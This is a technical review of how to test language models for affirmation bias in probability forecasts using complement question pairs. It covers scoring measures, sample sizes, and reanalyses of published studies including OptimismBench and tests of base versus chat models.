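The answer pairs 0.62 and 0.48, and 0.04 and 0.99, both give a V of about 0.0103. For the first pair, the square roots are √(0.62 × 0.52) = 0.5678 and √(0.38 × 0.48) = 0.4271. For the second, they are √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.0200 and √(0.96 × 0.99) = 0.9749. Each pair of square roots sums to about 0.9949, and V is −2 times the natural log of the unrounded sum.

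| Answers | Estimates of the event's chance (p and 1 − q) | Excess | V | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.62 and 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.0103 | 0.41 |
| 0.04 and 0.99 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0103 | 1.42 |

Both pairs narrowly fail. The excess is more than three times as large for 0.62 and 0.48 as for 0.04 and 0.99, but V is the same for both. The log-odds of the two estimates of the event's probability differ much more for 0.04 and 0.99, because the direct estimate of 0.04 is four times the 0.01 implied by the other answer. A tester who cares about rare disasters will prefer V or log-odds, and one who cares about decisions near even odds can use the excess.

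Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. Li and colleagues used the log-odds gap only as a secondary check, after replacing answers below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 0.99 with 0.99. The average gap was 0.41 for Jev and 2.15 for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities, a difference of 1.74. When they moved the limits to 0.05 and 0.95, the difference between the models shrank to 1.24. V is more robust because it becomes infinite only if a model gives 0 to both questions or 1 to both.

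V can't detect affirmation bias by itself because it doesn't show whether the excess is positive or negative. Answers of 0.52 and 0.38 have an excess of −0.10 and the same V as answers of 0.62 and 0.48. V also grows roughly with the square of the excess, so answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001. Small amounts of noise therefore add little to V, but a few pairs with excesses far from zero can dominate an average.

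Paleka and colleagues also offer a statistical version, which asks whether a violation is too large for a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the future 400 times:

|p + q − 1| / √( p(1−p) + q(1−q) + 0.001 )

A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129. The two pairs score 0.143 and 0.135, so both fail here too. The 400 is a convention that sets how strict the test is, not an estimate of any model's repeat noise.

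Andrews and Sarkar also use guaranteed profit, but at fixed prices and per dollar staked. For a single complement pair, their measure is half the absolute excess. With half a dollar staked on each ticket, the supplier pair costs 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 57.5 cents and always pays 50 cents, a guaranteed loss of 7.5 cents. Their figures and V are both called arbitrage profits, but they can't be compared because they are on different scales.

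### Why valence cancels and affirmation doesn't

A simple model shows what the excess measures. Let t be the true probability of the event, a the amount that affirmation bias adds to any answer, and v the amount that valence tilt adds to the answer about the good outcome and takes from the answer about the bad one. If the event is good news,

p = t + a + v
q = (1 − t) + a − v

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives

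E = p + q − 1 = 2a

The excess, p + q − 1, doesn't depend on t or v. Suppose the supplier has a 0.60 chance of delivering (t), and the model has an affirmation bias of 0.08 and an optimistic tilt of 0.10 (v). The model gives 0.78 for "Will it deliver?" (p) and 0.38 for "Will it not deliver?" (q). The excess is 0.16, twice the affirmation bias, and would be the same if the model were pessimistic, so it can't be used to measure valence. Averaging p with 1 − q, a common correction, removes the affirmation bias but not the tilt, leaving t + v, which is 0.70 here.

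Half the excess measures the affirmation bias in each wording only if the bias is equally strong in both. If it is a₁ in one and a₂ in the other, the excess is a₁ + a₂, and half of that may match neither. Half of Jev's excess is 0.027, but its errors were 0.047 on single labels and 0.007 on their negations. Valence also cancels only if it shifts the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. If valence raises the answer to "Will the supplier deliver?" by 0.10 and lowers the answer to "Will the supplier not deliver?" by only 0.04, it adds 0.06 to the excess.

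A constant a can't hold near 0 or 1 either, since adding 0.08 to 0.97 would give a probability above 1. One alternative is to add a constant to the log-odds of both answers. If the constant is 0.3, the excess is 0.15 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 and 0.03 for one with a true probability of 0.95. Jev's excess also shrinks towards the extremes, but a constant shift doesn't fit it exactly, because the log-odds gap would then be the same at every probability. Jev's average gap was 0.64 on the labels it was least sure about and 0.24 on those it was surest about. Reporting the excess separately for middling and extreme probabilities is safer than relying on a single value of a.

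### How many questions, how many repeats

The number of questions depends on how much the excess varies from one event to the next. If its standard deviation is s, a test needs roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

events to have an 80% chance of detecting a mean excess of d, in the sense that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Working back from the intervals that Li and colleagues report, s was about 0.06 for Jev and 0.17 for both readouts of Qwen3.8-27B. With s at 0.17, a tester needs about 90 events to detect an excess of 0.05 and nearly 570 to detect 0.02. With s at 0.06, about 70 events are enough to detect 0.02. These values of s come from items whose three pairs had been averaged, so a test with one pair per event will probably need more. A pilot run of 30 or so events gives a usable estimate of s.

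Adding events reduces the standard error more than repeating questions does. Suppose the excess varies between events with a standard deviation of 0.15, and repeat noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Asking about 100 events once each gives a standard error of 0.0158. Asking about each event four times reduces it only to 0.0152, while using the same number of requests on 400 different events reduces it to 0.0079. Repeats also helped little with actual models. Averaging Jev's two answers to each question lowered its mean absolute excess only from 0.064 to 0.063. Andrews and Sarkar gained little from averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, because 95% of its answers were identical all five times. At least some questions still need a second run, because the noise floor depends on it.

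Some replies will contain no usable number. Andrews and Sarkar asked again, while Matta and colleagues dropped the reply. In a paired test, dropping one answer means dropping the pair. The tester should report how many pairs were lost and which wording caused the losses, because if a model often refuses the negative question, the remaining pairs may be unrepresentative.

Confidence intervals should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole events. Each round draws events at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. All the wordings and repeats of each event stay together, and the mean excess is calculated for each round. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Li and colleagues used 5,000 rounds and resampled their 160 items rather than their 480 pairs, because the three pairs from one item share a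 text and tend to go wrong together. If the three always agreed, treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of √3, about 1.7.

Different events can also share a cause. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks on each of 50 dates and resampled the dates, since the same news may move both stocks. The tester should also resample questions about whether a central bank's rate will be below 4.00%, 3.75% or 3.50% on the same day as a group. To compare two models or two readouts, the tester should use the same resampled events for both and calculate the interval for the difference. Events that are hard for both then affect both results alike, which usually narrows the interval.

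## What paired tests on forecasting questions found

Researchers have tested language models on complement pairs about real future events since 2023. Most measured how far each pair's sum was from 1 but did not report whether it was too high or too low. The only signed average among the studies in this section is negative, the opposite of what affirmation bias predicts. The tests from before 2025 used models that have since been surpassed, so their numbers are out of date, but they are still worth studying because they are easy to misread.

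### PaLM 2 gave both sides too little

The signed result comes from Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* They tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from GleanGen, a prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees traded a virtual currency. PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so they set the forecast date at 1 August 2022 to give the model and the traders similarly recent information. On that day, 78 events in their main dataset were open. The model wrote its probability as a number.

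The researchers then reworded each event as its opposite. For example, "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". They subtracted each answer to a reversed question from 1 to get a second forecast of the original event.

| Source of the forecast | Mean forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 0.3280 | 0.1334 |
| PaLM 2, original question | 0.2529 | 0.1221 |
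| PaLM 2, one minus reversed question | 0.3965 | 0.1814 |

PaLM 2's answers to the reversed questions therefore averaged 0.6035. Adding 0.2529 gives 0.8564, so the mean excess over 1 is −0.14. There is no confidence interval, but sampling error is an unlikely explanation. If the 78 events are independent, a 95% interval would reach zero only if the excess had a standard deviation of about 0.65 across events, which is very large for a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1.

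Pratt and colleagues concluded that the model may have a bias towards low probabilities. Their Brier scores allow a more exact diagnosis. They report one score for the events that happened and another for those that didn't, and the overall score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of events in each group. Working backwards, about 20 of the 78 events happened, a share of 0.256. The mean excess then splits into the average error on each wording:

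−0.14 ≈ (0.253 − 0.256) + (0.604 − 0.744)

The average answer to the original questions almost exactly matched the share of events that happened, and nearly all of the shortfall came from the reversed questions. Chance could easily have moved that share by five percentage points in either direction, but the reversed questions would still account for most of the error.

That pattern suggests a problem with the negated wording. If PaLM 2 answered some negated questions as if the "not" were absent, it gave the same answer twice, and with an average answer of 0.2529 those pairs would have an average excess of −0.49. Doing this for about 29% of the events would explain the entire result, even if the model was coherent on the rest. The prompt may also have been awkward. Its standard version included the condition that the event "must happen" within a set number of days. If the negated version kept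 those words, the question was whether a candidate's failure to become president would happen by a deadline. The researchers did not try an opposite worded without "not", so the result doesn't distinguish a lean towards "no" from trouble with negation.

Reversing the questions also made the forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by about 50%. A Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error of 0.14 accounts for only 0.020 of the 0.059 increase, so subtracting a constant from the reversed forecasts would have recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss came from errors that varied from event to event.

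### Reasons raised the answers

With a short prompt, PaLM 2 beat the traders on the ordinary Brier score. None of the more elaborate prompts did better, including those that made the model break the event into steps, argue both sides or read news headlines. Pratt and colleagues suspected that the short prompt did well because it produced low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen.

The ranking reversed under a weighted Brier score, which averages the score for events that happened and the score for events that didn't. PaLM 2 scored 0.1955 and the traders 0.1746, where lower is better. The model did better than the traders on events that didn't happen (0.0503 against 0.0901) and worse on those that did (0.3407 against 0.2592).

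However, the weighted score is poor evidence of a bias because it favours higher forecasts whenever most events don't happen. A forecaster who answered 0.256 to every question would match the frequency of these events exactly but have a weighted score of 0.31. Answering 0.5 every time would give a better score, 0.25.

In a second, more informative check, the researchers asked PaLM 2 for forecasts twice, once with the number alone and once with a written rationale before the number. The probabilities were consistently higher with a rationale. They report no such comparison for the reversed questions, so two explanations remain open. Writing reasons may have raised the model's estimate of whatever the question described, which would be affirmation bias. Or it may have led the model to rate these particular events as more likely, in which case its probabilities for the reversed questions should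 have fallen. Either way, the excess of −0.14 comes from one model with one short prompt.

### Tests that left out the sign

Fluri and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, on the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They took 175 questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, and paired each with its negation. They excluded questions that resolved before 2025. The models reasoned before giving a probability. The researchers asked each question three times and used the median answer.

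The mean absolute excess was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. The sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs and 10.9% of GPT-4's. Much of GPT-3.5-turbo's excess came from the misread negations described earlier, whereas GPT-4 handled "not" correctly on these questions.

Some of this could be ordinary sensitivity to wording, which the researchers measured separately on 104 questions. They wrote each question in four ways with the same meaning and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest answers, which averaged 0.21 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the largest gap among four answers is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two. Two wordings would therefore differ by roughly 0.12 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.07 for GPT-4. GPT-4's 0.10 on complement pairs is not far above 0.07, so little of it needs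 to be attributed to a bias.

The prompt also put the same worked example before both questions in every pair. The example was a question about whether China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030, with the answer 0.9. If it drew the models' answers towards 0.9, it would have raised both and produced a positive excess that had nothing to do with affirmation bias. A tester who wants an example in the prompt could balance it with a second one whose answer is 0.1.

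Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some both with and without reasoning before the answer. For most of these set-ups, they used 200 complement pairs based on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 300 based on questions generated from news articles. The original questions all resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

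They also asked pairs of questions with the same meaning and scored them on the same scale. A pair failed if its arbitrage measure, V, was at least 0.01. The table gives the share of pairs that failed, with the average V in brackets.

| Model and questions | Question and its opposite | Question and a rewording |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, forecasting platforms | 58% (0.07) | 56% (0.07) |
| o1-mini, news articles | 52% (0.08) | 53% (0.06) |
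| GPT-4o mini, news articles | 43% (0.036) | 27% (0.013) |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed more than half of the complement pairs, but it failed just as many pairs in which the second question only reworded the first. Its answers were unstable, and the test gives no sign that asking about the opposite outcome made them worse. GPT-4o mini's average V, however, was nearly three times as high for opposites as for rewordings, so asking about the opposite outcome had an effect of its own. That effect could be affirmation bias, a bias towards "no", or difficulty with negation, because V measures the size of an inconsistency but not its direction.

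The paper's statistical measure also ignores the sign. But the individual forecasts are public, so anyone can average p + q − 1 across the pairs.

### Does failing the test go with bad forecasts?

If less coherent models also made worse forecasts, a tester could use complement pairs to compare forecasters before any events resolve. Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecasters' average V and their Brier scores. For complement pairs, it was 0.60 on the questions from forecasting platforms, so the less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. They tended to be more accurate on the questions from news articles, where the correlation was −0.36.

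Both correlations are imprecise because they come from at most fourteen forecasters, several of which share an underlying model. Even if all fourteen were independent, the 95% interval for the second would run from about −0.75 to 0.21. The first may also reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.55 with their Brier scores on the same platform questions, almost as high as the 0.60 for complement pairs.

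Checks based on other rules of probability predicted accuracy better than complement pairs did. One compares the probability that two events both happen with the product of the first event's probability and the second's probability given the first. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Complement pairs are the right test for affirmation bias, but a tester who also wants to predict accuracy should add this more demanding check.

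### The best-known evidence for a "yes" lean

The idea that language models lean towards "yes" when forecasting comes in large part from Schoenegger and colleagues. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions, asking each model each question three times where they could. The average forecast was 57.35%, and 14 of the 31 questions resolved yes. They report in their preprint that the average is significantly above 50%, with t(1006) = 86.20.

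That figure is wrong. A t statistic is the distance between the average and the benchmark, divided by the standard error. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 20.93 percentage points, so the standard error is 20.93/√1007 = 0.66. The average is 7.35 points above 50, which gives a t of 11.1. The printed value matches a test against 0.5:

(57.35 − 0.5)/0.6596 = 86.2

Somebody probably entered the benchmark as a fraction while the forecasts were in percentages.

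Even a t of 11.1 is much too high, because it treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent. Each question has about 32 forecasts, and these tend to agree. If they agreed completely, there would be only 31 separate observations. The standard error would be 3.76 points and t would be 1.96, which is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. The correct value lies between 1.96 and 11.1, depending on how much the models agreed.

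The right benchmark for the average forecast is the share of events that happened, which was 45% here, not 50%. The gap from that share is 12 points, and chance alone could produce it about one time in ten, as calculated in the first section.

A larger sample would reduce the role of chance but still couldn't establish affirmation bias, because nobody knows what the models would have said about the opposite questions. Three possible averages lead to three different conclusions:

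- If they had given the opposites an average of 43%, the pairs would sum to 1. The models would be coherent and would simply have misjudged these events.
- With an average of 55%, the opposites would be exactly right on average and the mean excess would be +0.12, as affirmation bias predicts.
- With an average of 30%, the mean excess would be −0.13, close to PaLM 2's.

The direction of the apparent lean also depends on which outcome the questions ask about. If the tournament had asked all 31 questions the other way round, the models, if coherent, would have given an average forecast of 43%, and 17 questions (55%) would have resolved yes. The same opinions would then have looked like a lean towards "no".

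The prompt may also have contributed. Schoenegger and colleagues told the models to write out their reasons before giving a number, and PaLM 2's forecasts rose when it did this in the experiment by Pratt and colleagues. Two of the twelve models Schoenegger and colleagues tested were versions of PaLM 2. This could help explain why the average was high in one study and low in the other, but the studies also used different questions and mostly different models.

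### Newer models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, several of them from 2026, on real events whose outcomes the researchers knew. Each prompt listed a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range. The returns came from 100 combinations of stock and date between August and December 2025. The researchers divided the possible returns into four bands and counted every combination of bands except none and all as an event, which gave 14 events in seven complementary pairs.

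A bettor could guarantee a profit by betting against a model's 14 answers. This profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. The more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). This relationship is much stronger than the one Paleka and colleagues found for complement pairs alone, perhaps because the profit reflects every logical relationship among the 14 events.

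GPT-OSS-120B's small profit also limits how large its affirmation bias could be. The guaranteed profit on all 14 events is at least the profit on any one complement pair, which is half of that pair's absolute excess. The mean absolute excess therefore cannot exceed 2 × 0.0021, or about 0.004. For questions to the same model about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, the profit was at most about 0.8 cents per dollar, which puts the limit at about 0.016. On these questions, asking whether something would happen had almost no effect on the model's answer.

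The limit of 0.004 may not apply to ordinary forecasting questions, though. The stock-return questions were unusual because the prompt supplied the history the model needed, and a model could count how often past returns fell within each band. Ordinary questions rely on information such as names and news. Naming the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less coherent.

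The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them made the model less coherent. One of the two largest increases in incoherence came from a note saying that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The note accompanied questions about both events and their complements, so a model that moved towards 70% each time would overrate both. The profit doesn't show the direction of the error, so it can't confirm that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to keep stray numbers out of a paired test.

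### Two tests that come close

*Latent Coherence* tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability, using invented scenarios. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. From the evidence in the prompt, a particular newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being a careful source. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

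0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The test uses a separate request for each of these probabilities and compares the model's direct answer about the closure with the figure calculated from its other answers.

A general lean towards "yes" should make the direct answer lower than the calculated one, and so the gap negative, in any model that has it. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to every correct answer. Its direct answer is 0.357, but the calculated figure is 0.308 × 0.164 + 0.792 × 0.424 = 0.386, because all four probabilities in the calculation include the extra 0.05. The gap is about −0.13 in log-odds.

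The average gaps actually fell on both sides of zero:

| Model | Average gap in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | −0.07 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.14 |

Gemini's gap is about what a bias of 0.05 would produce in the textile example, but the gaps for Haiku and DeepSeek have the opposite sign. This is weak evidence against a bias shared by all models, because other errors can also move the gap. Many of the claims in the test combine several facts, and a model that overrates such combinations would have a positive gap. A simpler check in the same study is closer to a paired test. It measured how far probabilities that should sum to 1, including those of an event and its negation, departed from that total. The median departure was between 0 and 0.02 for every model.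 The median can be small even if a minority of pairs are far off, and most of these questions came with evidence from which a model could calculate the answer.

GPT-5's nearly perfect result on complementary questions, reported by Imannezhad and colleagues, is the most favourable in the literature. Li and colleagues cite it as a sign that larger or reasoning models may be more coherent than the Qwen model they tested. It is not strong evidence for this, because GPT-5's recent answers were in its context and it only had to subtract, as the first section explained. Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect when they changed the format deliberately. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in one request made it more coherent, and asking about all 14 events at once brought the guaranteed profit almost to zero. The questions for GPT-5 also concerned the 2020 US election, years before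 the model's release, so its training data may have included the results. The GPT-5 study shows that the model can give consistent answers when they appear together, but it doesn't show that two users who ask opposite questions would get consistent forecasts.

### How large the bias could have been

Most of these studies discard the sign of the excess, but their results still limit the mean excess, which can't be further from zero than the mean absolute excess. This gives the limits for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 directly. For the stock-return test, the limit is twice the guaranteed profit.

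The arbitrage measure needs one more step. For a given excess E, V is smallest when the two answers are equal, and in that case V = −ln(1 − E²). Any other pair with the same excess has a higher V. Solving for E gives a limit on the mean absolute excess:

mean |E| ≤ √(1 − e^(−mean V))

For GPT-4o mini, with an average V of 0.036, the limit is 0.19.

| Test | Model | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Between −0.34 and +0.34 |
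| Fluri and colleagues | GPT-4 | Between −0.10 and +0.10 |
| Pratt and colleagues | PaLM 2 | −0.14 |
| Paleka and colleagues, news articles | o1-mini | Between −0.28 and +0.28 |
| Paleka and colleagues, news articles | GPT-4o mini | Between −0.19 and +0.19 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | GPT-OSS-120B | Between −0.004 and +0.004 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Mistral Small 3.2 | Between −0.40 and +0.40 |

Only the results for PaLM 2 and GPT-OSS-120B show much about whether a model has affirmation bias. PaLM 2's paired answers summed to less than 1, and GPT-OSS-120B's summed to almost exactly 1 on questions about stock returns. For the other models, the published scores are compatible with affirmation bias, its opposite or neither. The limits on the bias assume that every pair errs in the same direction, so the actual bias may be smaller.

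None of these studies reports the mean excess of a 2026 model on real forecasting questions that have since resolved. The stock-return test comes closest. Each model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered seven complement pairs on 100 occasions, so Andrews and Sarkar would need only to add the two answers in each of a model's 700 pairs and report the average difference from 100%, with its sign. That average would not show how the same models behave on questions about elections, wars and product launches, where the prompt contains no table of past results to count from.

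## Sixteen models asked about success and about failure

The largest set of signed results for recent models comes from OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama published in July 2026. It uses invented scenarios, not real forecasts. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the results as optimism, but the results are more informative about affirmation bias.

### The test and its results

OptimismBench has 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. In separate requests, the model gives the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not pass, each as a whole number from 0 to 100. The scenarios have no outcomes, so the test measures coherence, not accuracy.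 The model must give the number before one or two sentences of reasoning, so the written reasoning can't have raised the number, as it may have with PaLM 2.

Cho and Koshiyama asked each model each question five or ten times. Their score for each scenario, called Skew, is P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), which is the excess of the two probabilities' sum over 100, in percentage points.

| Model | Mean excess (points) | 95% interval |
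|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | 13.6 to 19.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | 10.6 to 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 10.9 to 15.3 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | 9.5 to 14.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | 9.0 to 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | 8.4 to 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 8.2 to 11.8 |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | 6.6 to 12.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | 6.9 to 12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 | 4.4 to 8.3 |
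| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 3.2 to 9.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | 3.4 to 6.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | 2.1 to 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −6.7 to −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −9.5 to −6.0 |

Every interval excludes zero. Within a model, the excess had a standard deviation of 6 to 12 points across scenarios. With that variation, 60 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a mean excess of about 2 to 4 points, so the test is large enough for effects of this size.

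Fifteen control items stated the probability outright, for example by giving a graduate programme's acceptance rate as 25%. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average offset was 0.00. A model that overlooked the negation would have answered 25 to both questions about the programme, an excess of −50, so these models can evidently handle an opposite question when the prompt gives the probability. The excess appears when they have to estimate it themselves. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern across studies. Its excess is 6.3 points here, but at most 0.4 points on Andrews and Sarkar's questions about the next day's stock return, where the prompt listed 60 past returns.

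### Why the score doesn't measure optimism

Swapping "success" and "failure" in the formula leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't show which of the two a model favours. As in any complement pair, a pure tilt towards good or bad outcomes cancels out. An optimistic model that answers 70 for success and 30 for failure scores zero, as does a pessimistic one that answers 30 for success and 70 for failure.

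In an example from Cho and Koshiyama's appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Both answers favour passing, but they sum to 92% rather than 100%, so Cho and Koshiyama score the pair −8 and call it pessimistic.

The paper's reading has some basis. It describes Skew as a measure of internal consistency, not of distance from the truth, and valence can also produce an excess if it affects the two answers unequally. The paper also splits each model's score into two parts, the average distance of each answer from 50. For GPT-5.4-mini, the parts are +7.3 for success and +5.8 for failure (another passage gives +6.7 and +6.4; both pairs add up to 13.1). The paper attributes this to inflation of both outcomes, not to optimism, and such inflation is a fair description of affirmation bias.

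The two parts also allow a better comparison of optimism. Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) removes the excess and gives one estimate of the chance of success. All the models received the same scenarios, so a more optimistic model should have a higher estimate. The last column below adds this estimate to the figures for the six models that Cho and Koshiyama analysed in this way.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Excess | Chance of success without the excess |
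|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The excess spans 21 points, but the estimates in the last column span only 5. Sonnet, the supposed pessimist, gives success about the same chance as Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the paper classes as optimists. These figures come from a five-run pilot and have no confidence intervals, and averaging removes affirmation bias completely only if the bias is equally strong in both wordings. Still, they give no reason to think Sonnet is unusually pessimistic. It stands out because it assigns too little probability to whichever outcome the question names.

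Cho and Koshiyama also conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks, because its answers average 6.6 points below 50% for success and 1.1 points below 50% for failure. This follows only if success and failure are equally likely on average, which nobody can know for invented scenarios. If the true chance of success averaged 43.4%, Sonnet's answers about success would be right on average and its answers about failure would be nearly 8 points too low.

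### Could the questions or the scoring cause the excess?

The authors changed as little wording as possible within each pair, using exact opposites such as "passes" and "does not pass". They flagged any pair whose sum was off by more than 20 points on average across all the models and reviewed it for lopsided wording. This filter can miss faulty pairs with smaller errors. It may also have made the average excess look smaller, because it singled out the most extreme pairs for revision.

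Some questions are also vague, such as whether a person will still be exercising "regularly" after some time. The bet on cultured meat uses the same imprecise word.

Faulty or vague pairs would tend to move all the models' scores in the same direction, so they can't easily explain why GLM-4.7-flash scores 24 points above Sonnet. But they could shift every score by a few points, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sign of a score near zero, such as Gemini Pro's +4.2.

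A harder problem is that the plain question describes the good outcome, while the question with "not" describes the bad one. Haiku's answers average 6.6 points higher for failure than for success. It may give bad outcomes higher probabilities regardless of wording, or it may overrate negated statements, as Qwen3.8-27B did when it wrote its probabilities for text labels. Scenarios that use "not" for the good outcome, such as "the factory does not close", would help to separate the two explanations.

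The scoring leaves out every answer of exactly 50, which made up between 2% and 30% of responses, depending on the model. The authors treat these answers as refusals, but 50 is a sensible reply to a deliberately ambiguous scenario. Answering 50 for both success and failure is also coherent, so leaving these answers out could exaggerate the excess. When the authors put them back, however, no model's score moved by more than 1.3 points and none changed sign.

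The sign also stayed the same when the system prompt changed and when the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, changed. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or as a close friend, instead of a stranger, moved the estimates of the two models tested by less than 2 points, which is evidence against flattery of the user as the explanation. One sentence of context had a much larger effect. Average estimates with an encouraging sentence and with a discouraging one differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, but GPT-5.4's excess stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative.

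### Base models and chat models

Cho and Koshiyama gave the same 60 pairs to eleven open-weight base models and to the chat models built from them. Each chat model shares its architecture and original training with its base model, so a difference between the two should come from post-training.

| Model | Base excess | Chat excess | Change | Usable replies from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
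| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
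| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

The excess fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. If five falls and four rises were assigned to these nine models at random, they would split exactly by family once in 126 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because models from one developer share training methods and so aren't independent.

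Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias. The table supports a weaker claim, that post-training shifts the excess in a direction that depends on the model family. The sign changed in only six of the eleven models, and in two of those one of the figures is within half a point of zero. Post-training also didn't reliably make the models more coherent. It moved Llama-3.2-1B much closer to zero and Qwen3-1.7B further away. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

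The missing replies matter most for Mistral, where nearly nine in ten of the base model's replies were unusable. They can't explain the rise in the Llama family, because the two Llama models with nearly complete data showed the largest rises.

A model may give a usable number that has little to do with the question. If it wrote 33 after every prompt, its excess would be −34, close to that of the base version of Llama-3.2-1B. If it always wrote 68, its excess would be +36, the same as the Gemma chat model's. The averages don't rule this out for such small models. A tester can check by correlating the answers about success with the answers about failure across scenarios. The correlation should be strongly negative if the model is responding to the question, and near zero if it is just giving its usual number regardless of the question.

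Post-training can also change the excess by teaching a model to handle "not". In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He measured how well the answers separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where zero is chance and 4.54 is the maximum. The base version of the Swiss model Apertus scored −0.88, so it tended to rank false statements as truer than true ones. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, it scored 4.54. But the base version of Qwen3-8B already had the maximum score, so learning to handle "not" probably doesn't explain the 14-point fall in its excess. Laubrock didn't test any Llama models, so the explanation remains possible for them. His test also used true-or-false answers about geography, not probabilities of events.

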